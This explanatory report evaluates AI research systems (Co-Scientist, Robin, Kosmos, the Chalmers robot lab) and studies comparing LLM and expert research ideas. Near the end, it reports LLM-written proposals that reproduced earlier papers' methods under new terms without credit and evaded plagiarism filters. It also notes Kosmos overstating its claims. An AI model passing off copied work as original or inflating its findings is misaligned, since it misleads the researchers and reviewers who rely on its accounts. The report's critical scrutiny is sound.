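Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a and the control cells, and suggest that the drug may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. But the control cells were more sensitive to the drug than two of the four leukaemia lines, so a patient with a cancer like MOLM-13 would need a dose that harms other cells first. The idea was only partly new, because other researchers had already studied KIRA6's target in this leukaemia. Co-Scientist rated the hypothesis as moderately novel.

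The *Nature* paper also reports seven drug combinations that the system proposed. In MOLM-13 cells, most of the combinations worked better than the drugs' separate effects would predict. In KG-1a cells, the results were mixed, and some drugs weakened each other's effects. It is hard to judge these results without knowing how combinations chosen by clinicians would have done in the same test.

Nature Asia reports that the team thinks the treatments would need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment. A drug that kills cells in a dish may not reach a tumour at a safe dose.

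### Targets for liver fibrosis

Unlike the leukaemia study, the liver study directly compared Co-Scientist's choices with a scientist's. Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue that can end in liver failure. Epigenomic changes alter how genes are switched on and off without changing the DNA sequence. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), based at Stanford University, asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about whether these changes help to cause fibrosis. Experts then picked three of the system's 15 top-ranked hypotheses.

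The system suggested blocking three kinds of protein: histone deacetylases, DNMT1 and BRD4. For comparison, Gary Peltz, a member of the Stanford group, read the literature and chose two other targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

The researchers tested drugs against all of these on tiny clusters of human liver cells grown from stem cells. They added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, a protein that triggers scarring. Cells that produced collagen, the main material of scar tissue, glowed under the microscope, so the researchers could track scarring and cell death together.

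| Target | Who proposed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Histone deacetylases** | Co-Scientist | The drug vorinostat blocked scarring without harming cells |
| **BRD4** | Co-Scientist | Three different drugs blocked scarring without harming cells |
| **DNMT1** | Co-Scientist | No reduction in scarring, and the drug was toxic |
| **EZH2** | Peltz | No reduction in scarring |
| **SMARCA2/4** | Peltz | No reduction in scarring |

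Vorinostat is already an approved cancer drug, which could shorten the path to a trial. It also reduced TGFβ-induced changes in DNA packaging by 91%.

Two successes out of three against none out of two is encouraging, but the numbers are far too small to show that the system chooses better than scientists do. The comparison was also between one person's reading of the literature and suggestions that experts had already filtered. Gottweis and colleagues call the system's targets novel, but in the same sentence say that these targets had supporting preclinical evidence, so the suggestions extended existing work. The drugs were also given at the same time as the trigger for scarring, so the experiment shows only that they can prevent scars, while most patients need a treatment for scars they already have.

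### The bacterial finding

The third case drew the most attention, because Co-Scientist reached the same conclusion as a then-unpublished study. It concerned capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs, which are stretches of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They depend on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a protein shell, called a capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A cf-PICI makes its own capsid but no tail.

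José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had spread to several bacterial species. They found that cf-PICIs can use tails from different phages, which gives them access to different bacteria. Before publishing this finding, they gave Co-Scientist the same question. In two days it produced a ranked list of hypotheses, and the top one was that cf-PICIs interact with a variety of phage tails to widen their host range.

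The researchers posed the question and had already done the experiments, so the test could only measure whether the system's answer matched theirs. Costa told the BBC that the main hypothesis mirrored results that had taken the group several years, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses*. Those years included the laboratory work that showed the idea to be true, which Co-Scientist did not do, so its two days can't be compared directly with the group's several years.

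There is no sign that the answer leaked. Horizons reports that the group had withheld its results because of a pending patent. The dispute is about how much of the answer was already in the material the system received.

Gottweis and colleagues call this material minimal background information. In the preprint, they specify that it was a one-page brief and two papers, including the one that first described cf-PICIs. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature* (Alqurainy and colleagues, 2023) comes from Penadés's own group. The system therefore already had the finding that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. It had to suggest that they take tails from many different phages, and that this explains their presence in many species.

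Penadés accepted much of this point. He told *New Scientist* in 2025 that everything had already been published in separate pieces, which the system had put together. The magazine also reported that the group had not seen the answer sooner because, in 2023, the researchers believed that cf-PICIs could only take tails from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that cf-PICIs could also take tails from outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have succeeded partly because it did not start from this assumption, or because it failed to take it into account.

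On this evidence, the system made a useful inference that experts had missed for a short time. But the people who framed the question and chose the background material already knew the answer. They could have unintentionally pointed the system towards it by leaving out whatever had turned out to be irrelevant. A scientist with an open question cannot filter the material this way. A fairer test would use many unpublished findings, have someone who did not know the answers prepare the material, and count failures as well as successes.

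Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she was not surprised an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge. She was more concerned that other scientists could not easily repeat the work without Google, because it needs so much computing power. Google has since published the system's prompts and an outline of its code, but not the full code. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) also announced a version for individual researchers.

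### Who made the decisions

People chose the research area and set most of the question in all three cases. In the liver study, the researchers decided to study fibrosis and look for epigenomic causes. Co-Scientist then selected proteins as possible causes and recommended ways to test them, including a method that measures gene activity in single cells, which the group later used. Co-Scientist had less choice in the bacterial study because the researchers had specified the exact question.

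Co-Scientist and human experts both had a part in selecting the outputs. The tournament reduced a large number of hypotheses to a short list, from which experts chose five of 30 drugs and three of 15 fibrosis hypotheses. This makes it difficult to credit the laboratory successes to either the system or the experts. Neither study compared the success rate of the experts' choices with that of random picks from the same list, which would have shown how much the experts' judgement added.

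An oncologist also screened the system's written proposals for new cancer uses of existing drugs, removing those that seemed clinically implausible. Other oncologists then gave high marks to the remaining 78. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the screening may have raised the scores.

Co-Scientist and the researchers shared the decisions about whether to continue or stop. During a run, the Evolution agent chooses which ideas to develop, and the supervisor agent can end the run. Once a hypothesis reached the laboratory, people decided what to do with the result. In the leukaemia work they moved from single drugs to combinations, and in the liver work they singled out vorinostat. Because people handle this step, Co-Scientist is a tool under King's definition. Gottweis and colleagues hope eventually to connect it to automated laboratories, so that it can test its hypotheses and learn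 from the results.

Even in its present form, Co-Scientist could influence research agendas across projects. Gottweis and colleagues warn that wide use of such systems could make research directions more alike. If the same model generates and ranks hypotheses for thousands of scientists, many of them could end up testing similar ideas, even if each chooses their own goal.

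## What did Robin, Kosmos and a robot laboratory find, and what was left to people?

Co-Scientist stops after producing a list of hypotheses. Robin, a system from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses the laboratory results and uses them to propose the next experiments. Its successor, Kosmos, works on data that scientists have already collected. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have connected language models to the robot Eve, so their system can run its own experiments on yeast.

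### Robin's loop

To start Robin, a scientist enters the name of a disease. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe three agents that do most of the work. Crow writes short summaries of the scientific literature, Falcon writes longer ones, and Finch analyses experimental data by writing and running code. The loop has five steps:

1. Robin sends Crow general questions about the disease and uses the answers to list ten mechanisms that might cause it.
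2. For each mechanism, Crow reports on an assay that could show whether a drug acts on it. A language model compares the reports in pairs, and the top-ranked one sets the experimental strategy.
3. Robin proposes 30 drugs to test in this assay. Falcon evaluates each one, and the language model ranks them in a second tournament.
4. People choose drugs from the ranking, run the experiment and upload the data. They also name the kind of analysis they want.
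5. Finch analyses the data, and Robin uses the findings to suggest follow-up experiments and a new list of drugs.

The loop continues until a person is satisfied with a drug candidate.

Finch can reach different results from the same data because the analysis requires judgement calls, such as which cells to exclude as damaged. Robin can therefore run ten Finch analyses in parallel and keep the findings that most of them share.

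Robin uses a language model as a judge to rank the drugs. Experts compared pairs of Robin's proposals, and another model turned their choices into the judge's prompt. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice as many as expected by chance. When shown the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. These results are evidence that the judge imitates the experts well, but they aren't evidence that either can tell which drugs will work.

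Robin originally chose which agent to call next. It almost always called them in the same order, so the team replaced these choices with a fixed program.

### The search for a drug against blindness

The researchers chose dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss that has few treatments. After reviewing 151 papers, Robin chose to target the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that supports the eye's light-sensitive cells, partly by swallowing and digesting the material they shed. This process, called phagocytosis, works less well in patients, and Robin proposed looking for drugs to strengthen it.

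Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and listed 30 drug candidates. The researchers tested the top five, one of which was a combination of two compounds. (*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, FutureHouse's announcement by Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), gives the number as ten.) Robin had suggested an assay that fed the cells labelled fragments of light-sensitive cells, but the researchers instead used beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, because these were easier to get. They tested each drug at the highest concentration they found for it in the literature.

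Finch's analysis singled out Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase, or ROCK, as did a human analysis of the same data. Robin next suggested measuring how the drug changes gene activity. The researchers ran the experiment, and one of them did the first stage of data processing. Finch then found that the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells, had tripled. Ghareeb and colleagues see the pump as a possible drug target, but don't yet know whether the change is specific to Y-27632 or would follow from anything that boosts phagocytosis.

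In the second round, the researchers tested ten of Robin's new suggestions. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japan has approved for treating glaucoma. In Finch's analysis, it increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells, but in a human analysis, the increase was a more modest 1.75-fold. The gap is hard to explain, because the two analyses followed similar steps and differed mainly in that the human one subtracted a background signal, which proved minimal.

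The comparison between the two ROCK inhibitors is also uneven, because the cells received ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison needs more doses and longer exposure.

Rodriques and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the intellectual framework was "entirely AI-driven". This overstates Robin's part, because people chose the disease, altered the assay, set the doses and told Finch which analysis to run. Ghareeb and colleagues also report that Finch depends heavily on prompts written by experts. The *Nature* version of May 2026, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery*, claims more narrowly that Robin automates hypothesis generation and data analysis. Its abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), also changes the preprint's "experimental plans" to "experimental directions"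 in describing what Robin produced.

### How new was the idea?

Ghareeb and colleagues argue that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for dry macular degeneration on the ground that they improve phagocytosis. Other scientists had already suggested the drugs for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels damage the retina. The effect on phagocytosis was also known. In 2021, Yingyu Mao and Silvia Finnemann reported that blocking Rho kinase restores phagocytosis in retinal cells that lack a receptor for it. Robin's own search had found a paper in which Y-27632 helped human cells that were poor at phagocytosis. (Finnemann later became one of the authors of the *Nature* version, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2026), *A Multi-agent System for Automating Scientific Discovery*.)

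Robin's contribution was to connect this effect to a disease nobody had proposed it for. Trying ripasudil was a smaller step, because another ROCK inhibitor had already worked and doctors already use ripasudil in the eye.

According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the researchers accept that this was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to the unexpected move with which the program AlphaGo surprised Go experts in 2016. Andrew White, one of the project's supervisors, welcomed the complaint that the idea was obvious in retrospect, because it meant people found the idea believable. He added that what matters is whether it helps patients. That is a fair defence of the drug's usefulness, but it doesn't settle whether the idea was new. In a commentary on the Robin and Co-Scientist papers, reported by Clinical Laboratory International, Elemento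 observed that the confirmed hypotheses in both mostly recombine facts from the literature.

The *Nature* version also reports success with KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. KL001 has a better claim to novelty than ripasudil, because Rodriques and colleagues know of no earlier proposal to improve phagocytosis in this way. But nobody has ever given KL001 to people, while ripasudil has an established safety record. The evidence for both comes from cells in a dish.

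### Kosmos and its shared record

FutureHouse's commercial spinout, Edison Scientific, released Kosmos in November 2025 and took over FutureHouse's platform. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) designed the system to overcome a problem with earlier agents, which tended to lose track of their findings on long projects because a language model can take in only so much text at once.

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and an objective. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks in parallel, some searching the literature and others analysing the data. It adds summaries of the results to a shared record, which Mitchener and colleagues call a structured world model, and uses this record to choose the next cycle's tasks.

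In one run on ageing mouse brains, the researchers asked why neurons in one region, the entorhinal cortex, are especially vulnerable. Kosmos found that a gene called *Atp10a* was more active there than in neurons elsewhere in the cortex. A literature search identified it as the gene for a flippase, a protein that keeps certain fat molecules on the inner side of the cell membrane. The gene's activity fell with age, so Kosmos checked whether related genes made up for the loss, but nine of them had declined as well. It then proposed that the fat molecules end up on the outside of the ageing neurons, where they act as an "eat me" signal to microglia, the brain's immune cells. In a further analysis, it found that the microglial genes that respond to this signal were more active.

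A Kosmos run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, it includes 166 data analyses, which produce about 42,000 lines of code, and 36 literature searches, which cover 1,500 papers. When Kosmos marks the objective complete, it writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

### Checking the statements

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts repeated the analysis or searched the literature, without access to Kosmos's code or citations. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

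| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Data analysis** | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| **Literature review** | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| **Interpretation** | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| **All statements** | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was much better at calculating results than at interpreting them. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and evaluators noticed that it tends to overstate its claims. The figure for interpretation is based on only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

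The company's announcement, *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025), gives 79.4% as the accuracy of Kosmos's "conclusions". But most of the 102 statements were individual findings from the data or the literature. The interpretations are closest to what a scientist would call conclusions, and two in five of them failed.

Each report section makes about 25 claims, so at the overall error rate a reader can expect around five to be wrong. There is no reliable automatic way to identify the errors, and Mitchener and colleagues say that picking out the valuable discoveries takes experts a lot of time. The check also did not cover whether Kosmos had chosen worthwhile analyses.

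### Seven discoveries

Mitchener and colleagues present seven results from Kosmos, which differ a good deal in how much they add to existing work.

| Subject | Kind | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooling in mouse brains** | Reproduced | The brain recycles the building blocks of DNA and RNA |
| **Perovskite solar cells** | Reproduced | Humidity during heating is the main cause of failure |
| **Wiring of neurons in five species** | Reproduced | Numbers of connections follow the same type of distribution |
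| **Heart scarring** | Extended | More of the protein SOD2 may mean less scarring |
| **Type 2 diabetes** | Extended | A protective DNA variant may act through the gene *SSR1* |
| **Alzheimer's disease** | New method | A way to estimate when a group of proteins starts to decline |
| **Ageing neurons in mice** | New finding | Loss of flippases may mark neurons for removal |

The reproduced results show that Kosmos can analyse data competently and reach much the same conclusions as specialists. In the cooling study, its estimates of the largest chemical changes matched the original ones almost perfectly, as expected, because both analyses used the same data. The neuron study is weaker evidence because its preprint was already public and may have been in the models' training data. Mitchener and colleagues reran that study with older models, which reproduced the main results. In the solar-cell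 study, Kosmos also found that electrical current falls as solvent vapour increases. The researchers had not reported this relationship but later confirmed it.

The team checked the new finding about ageing neurons against a second mouse dataset and one from people with Alzheimer's disease. Both showed a similar pattern, although the effect was smaller in the second mouse dataset. All three datasets measure gene activity, so they can't show whether the fat molecules really reach the surface or whether microglia remove the neurons. Rodriques and Hinks said laboratory tests were under way.

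The objectives that people typed in show how much direction Kosmos received. In the diabetes study, the objective was to rank DNA variants by the probability that each is causal, the agreement between types of data, and the experimental evidence. Kosmos chose how to combine these criteria, multiplying the probability by one plus the scores for the other two. Mitchener and colleagues write that it devised this ranking score "without explicit instruction", but combining criteria it was given is a much smaller contribution than that phrase implies.

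People also changed their instructions based on earlier runs. In the solar-cell prompt, researchers warned Kosmos that it had previously miscalculated one of the measurements and told it which values to trust. In the Alzheimer's study, researchers compared reports from the eighth and thirty-fifth cycles and found the earlier one more coherent. They wrote new titles and summaries based on that report, and Kosmos used them to generate the final version.

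### The SOD2 finding

The heart study is the most debatable of the four results that Mitchener and colleagues count as new contributions. Kosmos used Mendelian randomisation, a method that relies on the random way people inherit genes. Some people inherit variants that give them more SOD2, an antioxidant enzyme, in their blood. If these people also have less scarring of the heart, the enzyme is a more likely cause than diet or income, because neither affects which variants a person inherits. Kosmos found this pattern, and SOD2 was the strongest candidate among the proteins it tested.

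This is arguably a contribution, because earlier evidence for SOD2 came from mice and from a correlation in people, while the new analysis supports a causal effect in people. But a team at Stanford was already preparing a paper that applied the same approach to the same data, and Kosmos's objective named the methods and software packages to use. Kosmos and the human analysts each found 32 significant proteins, 31 of which were the same. This agreement shows that Kosmos carried out the method correctly, but it adds little to the evidence that SOD2 protects the heart, because any flaw in the data or the method would affect both analyses.

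The biology is also uncertain. SOD2 is known mainly for its work inside cells, so the variants might protect the heart there while its level in the blood merely reflects it. The measure of scarring was a magnetic resonance reading that also rises when tissue swells. Kosmos also suggested that one variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule attaches to the gene's messenger RNA, but target databases list no predicted site at that position. The first attempt at one of the supporting analyses failed because of data errors, and Kosmos switched to another method without repairing the failed analysis.

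Mitchener and colleagues disclose these problems. By their account, the finding is best described as a correct repetition of an analysis that people had designed, with a speculative mechanism added.

### Six months of work in a day

Edison Scientific's best-known claim is that Kosmos does six months of a scientist's work in one run. The figure comes from a survey of seven scientists who had supplied objectives and received the results. On average, they estimated that their laboratories would have needed 6.14 months to produce similar findings. Rodriques and Hinks write that they were very sceptical of this number at first, but they offer two other estimates to support it.

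One adds up the tasks in a run, allowing 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for a data analysis. At 1,500 papers and 166 analyses, this gives:

1,500 × 0.25 hours + 166 × 2 hours = 707 hours

At 174 working hours a month, that is about 4.1 months. More than half of the total is reading time, and few scientists would read 1,500 papers to answer one of these questions. The calculation measures how much Kosmos processed, so a less selective literature search would make it look more productive.

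The other estimate uses the three reproduced discoveries, each of which had taken human scientists about four months. Rodriques and Hinks admit they don't know how much of that time the scientists spent on each one.

The survey has the same weakness, because it asked for elapsed calendar time, and six months in a laboratory includes teaching, other projects and waiting for colleagues. It also asked respondents to count only from when the data arrived, which leaves out collecting the data, the slowest part of much biology. The estimates also don't subtract the time needed to check the reports. Together, the estimates make it plausible that a run saves weeks or months of analysis, but they can't support a precise figure.

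The survey also compared runs of different lengths. The estimated human time roughly doubled between the fifth and twentieth cycles. Rodriques and Hinks doubt that the gains would continue indefinitely, because longer runs are more likely to go down "rabbit holes" pursuing chance correlations.

### The robot laboratory at Chalmers

Robin and Kosmos both depend on people for laboratory work. In the Chalmers system, which the university announced in September 2026, machines do most of that work. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) combined Eve and other robots with a language model and an older kind of AI that reasons with logical rules.

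The older methods generated the hypotheses. The researchers built a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast. One program searched it for patterns, such as a group of yeast strains that all grow poorly in lithium. A statistical model then looked for links between these patterns and the levels of amino acids inside the cells, which produced 1,933 hypotheses. For example, strains with low resistance to lithium tend to contain little of the amino acid arginine, so adding arginine might help yeast survive lithium.

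The system prioritizes the hypotheses with the strongest statistical links. It uses the language model, GPT-4o, only after this step. One agent writes several experimental plans, another picks the best, and a third turns it into machine-readable instructions. The robots mix the ingredients, grow the yeast for 20 hours and measure its growth and chemistry. A control with a different amino acid shows whether the effect is specific.

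Brunnsåker and colleagues report nine hypotheses. In three cases, the effect on the yeast's resistance was in the predicted direction and specific:

- Arginine made caffeine more harmful to yeast.
- Glutamate made it more sensitive to spermine, a compound found in living cells.
- Aminoadipate, a compound related to the amino acid lysine, partly protected it from formic acid.

Only the arginine experiment also confirmed the other half of its hypothesis, that the added compound would build up inside the cells. Three other hypotheses had the direction of the effect wrong, and three showed no clear effect, including the one about arginine and lithium. The predictions were therefore right in three of the six cases where there was an effect, no better than guessing, although six cases are too few to judge the method. Some failures were still informative. For example, the system had predicted that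 lysine would make yeast more vulnerable to very high sugar levels, but lysine strongly protected the yeast.

The system chose the aminoadipate experiment based on its own earlier results. After an experiment with formic acid, a statistical model ranked the chemicals in the cells by how well they predicted growth, and the system tested the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock. It found partial protection, but both substances are highly toxic to yeast on their own, which complicates the result. Another hypothesis needed no new experiment because the system searched its records and found an earlier one that contradicted the hypothesis.

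People prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates by hand, transferred files between machines that were not on a network, and reviewed every plan for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the system needs no intellectual input from people beyond setting its scope and limits. Those limits were narrow. Like Adam's, nearly all the hypotheses tested had a single form, here that a nutrient changes how yeast copes with a stress. Brunnsåker and colleagues found that GPT-4o struggled with more complicated combinations, and they suggest trying newer models. King, the study's senior author, says in Wik (2026), *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, that human scientists remain essential for defining research priorities.

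### Who decided what

The four decisions that make up a research agenda fell to people and machines in different proportions.

| Decision | Robin | Kosmos | Chalmers system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Area** | People chose the disease | People chose the dataset and field | People chose yeast and the facts to search |
| **Question** | Robin chose the mechanism and proposed the drugs | People set the objective, and Kosmos chose questions within it | The system chose among hypotheses of a fixed form |
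| **Continue or stop** | Robin proposed the next round, and people decided whether to run it | Kosmos decided during a run, and people decided whether to run it again | The system proposed a follow-up and ruled out one hypothesis from old data |
| **Which results to show** | People | People, who also rewrote part of one report | People, who reported successes and failures |

Of the three systems, Robin had the most influence on the research question. A request to find a treatment for a disease leaves far more open than a request to rank DNA variants by four criteria, and Robin's choice of phagocytosis shaped everything that followed. The Chalmers team was the most open about how it selected results to report. It reported nine hypotheses, including six that did not work as predicted, whereas the seven Kosmos discoveries are highlights. Rodriques and Hinks say they often run Kosmos several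 times on the same objective to see where it goes, so readers can't tell how many runs produced nothing useful.

Kosmos had the most control over when to continue and when to change course. In the study of ageing neurons, it dropped one explanation when the data contradicted it and developed another. But it had this control partly because scientists can't intervene between cycles. Mitchener and colleagues list this as a limitation because it stops people from steering a run towards more promising questions.

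## Are research ideas from language models more novel than experts' ideas?

Elemento's comment that Robin and Co-Scientist mostly recombine known facts could also apply to many human hypotheses, so judging the systems fairly requires comparing them directly with people. In a large 2024 comparison, expert reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than other experts' ideas. But later work found that some ideas that looked new had close published sources, and that models' ideas resemble one another more than people's do.

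### The 2024 comparison

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text), most of them doctoral students. Forty-nine each wrote an idea and 79 reviewed ideas, with 24 doing both. All the ideas were about prompting, or finding better ways to instruct a language model, because such projects are cheap to carry out. Si and colleagues set seven topics, including reducing social bias, writing better computer code and estimating how confident a model should be in its answers.

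Each writer picked a topic and had ten days to write a proposal. They spent an average of 5.5 hours on it and earned $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best ideas. For every human proposal, a language model wrote one on the same topic, with the same instructions, sample proposal and template. The template asked for a problem, a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan, worked examples and a fallback plan. People therefore chose the research area for both sides, and the study compared only the choice of question and method within it.

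Reviewers might have recognised machine-written text by its style, so a language model rewrote every proposal in the same style. Chenglei Si then checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts could tell machine-written proposals from human ones only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. (In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four experts correctly identified 79% of the machine-written physics proposals.) But the rewriting kept the names of methods, so reviewers still saw titles such as "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which can make an ordinary method sound unusual.

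### From 4,000 ideas to 200

The machine ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in June 2024. For each topic, the system retrieved up to 120 papers from Semantic Scholar and generated 4,000 short ideas. The prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them.

The language model mostly repeated its earlier ideas. Si and colleagues measured this with a program that converts each idea into a list of numbers, so that ideas with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were not duplicates, and each new batch contained a smaller share of new ones. The true number of distinct ideas may be even lower, since "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" had a similarity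 of 0.77 and so counted as different ideas.

The system expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals and discarded about 1% as unoriginal or impractical. Claude then ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs over a five-round tournament. When tested on pairs of conference papers, Claude had picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4% of the time. On the ideas in the study, its rankings matched the reviewers' scores only 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

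The reviewers scored three sets of 49 ideas: the experts' ideas, the ideas that the model ranked highest, and ideas that Si picked by hand from the model's proposals. The last two sets had 17 ideas in common.

### The scores

Each idea received two to four blind reviews, and reviewers spent about half an hour on each review. The table gives the average scores out of 10. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the experts' ideas in a test that treats each review as a separate data point.

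| | Experts' ideas | Model's ideas, ranked by the model | Model's ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novelty** | 4.84 | 5.64* | 5.81* |
| **Excitement** | 4.55 | 5.19* | 5.46* |
| **Feasibility** | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| **Expected effectiveness** | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| **Overall** | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34* |

Si and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large, with a Bonferroni correction, which sets a higher bar when a study makes several comparisons. This first analysis treats every review as independent. But two reviews of the same idea tend to be alike, as do two reviews by the same lenient person, so the researchers also ran the analysis in other ways:

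- **One average per idea:** The model's top-ranked ideas scored 5.62 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.86 (p = 0.03).
- **One difference per reviewer:** The 70 reviewers who saw both kinds rated the model's top-ranked ideas 0.94 points higher for novelty on average (p < 0.01).
- **A mixed-effects model**, which allows for differences between reviewers, ideas and topics together: The novelty gap was 0.76 points (p = 0.02).

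The novelty result is therefore robust, but the other results are weaker. When each idea's scores were averaged into one, only the model ideas that Si picked scored significantly higher than the experts' ideas on excitement, and neither set of model ideas scored significantly higher overall. The abstract describes the model's ideas as slightly less feasible, but this difference was not significant in any of the analyses.

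The novelty gap is also modest in practical terms. On the review form, a 5 meant that an idea differed from existing work but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant that it probably differed enough. The experts' ideas averaged just below 5, and the model's averaged between 5 and 6.

### Did the experts offer their best ideas?

Research ideas from language models are probably not more novel than experts' ideas. Of the 49 expert writers, 37 came up with their idea for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The model's 49 ideas were the top-ranked of about 28,000 across the seven topics. This is a fair comparison for someone who wants a good idea and can generate thousands, but it doesn't show that a model's typical idea is more novel than an expert's.

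The result can reverse when the human ideas are stronger. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) reports a small blind check in which one expert compared 30 machine-generated ideas with human ideas already validated as novel. The expert preferred the human idea every time and judged none of the machine ideas novel. This evidence is limited because it reflects one person's view, the machine ideas came from a short prompt, and most of the pairs were ones that a model judge had got wrong.

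The reviewers in the 2024 study also disagreed a good deal. Si and colleagues split them into two groups, used one group's scores to find the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other group agreed. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 66% for the NeurIPS committees and 50% by chance. Random disagreement makes any one idea's score unreliable, but it can't explain why the average favoured the model. A preference shared by the reviewers could explain it. Their overall scores closely followed their scores for novelty and excitement and had almost no relation to feasibility. They also often complained that the model's ideas were vague, and a vague idea is harder to match with an existing paper.

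### Three meanings of novelty

The review form asked whether an idea was creative and different from existing work. It encouraged reviewers to search for related papers, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to a paper to show that an idea was not new. Still, half an hour leaves little time for searching, so much depended on what the reviewer already knew. An idea can be novel in at least three senses:

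- A reviewer has not come across it.
- Nobody has published it.
- Other researchers would be unlikely to propose it.

An idea can be novel in one sense and not in another. A lake biologist may never have heard of predicting algal blooms from satellite images, even if specialists in remote sensing have published on it for years. The idea of trying the latest forecasting method on a nearby lake may be unpublished, but a dozen groups could think of it. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, warns that asking experts how novel an idea seems and checking its overlap with published ideas measure different things.

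The 2024 scores mainly show that the ideas were unfamiliar to reviewers. Other researchers have since tested whether such ideas already appear in the literature and whether they differ from what people would propose.

### Looking for the sources

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that 50 machine-written research documents copied earlier work, and to look for the sources. Thirty-six were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with a slightly cheaper version of the 2024 study's system and the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by the 2024 version of The AI Scientist.

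The experts scored each document from 1, for a completely original idea, to 5, for a method that matches one or two earlier papers point by point. A 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier papers' authors to check the scores of 4 and 5. These authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Counting another six cases, for which Gupta and Pruthi could not get confirmation, would bring the share to 36%.

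One confirmed case was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", an example from the 2024 study. It proposes estimating how confident a language model is by comparing several of its answers. Each step corresponds to a step in a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun, but with different terms. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how similar the answers are, becomes a "resonance graph". The 2024 reviewers gave the proposal an average overall score of 6, just above the acceptance threshold for a major conference.

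A rough calculation suggests that hidden sources could account for the model's higher novelty score. Suppose a quarter of the model's ideas in the 2024 study had such sources, and reviewers who knew them would have given those ideas a 2 for novelty. The model's average would fall from 5.64 to about 4.7, slightly below the experts' 4.84. The experts' average might fall too if someone checked their ideas for hidden sources as carefully.

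Nobody has done that search, which is the main weakness of Gupta and Pruthi's study. Without human proposals for comparison, it can't show that models copy more than people do. Si and colleagues removed one of their original 50 human ideas because it essentially paraphrased a published abstract. Telling experts to expect copying also makes false positives more likely. The published counts imply that authors replied about 18 documents and lowered six of the scores to 3 or below. But the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources.

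Si and colleagues' system had a filter for unoriginal ideas, but the copied proposals passed it. Gupta and Pruthi tested this kind of filter by having GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the copy 88.8% of the time when it was given the original paper, and 51.3% of the time when it first had to find the paper through Semantic Scholar. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals it checked.

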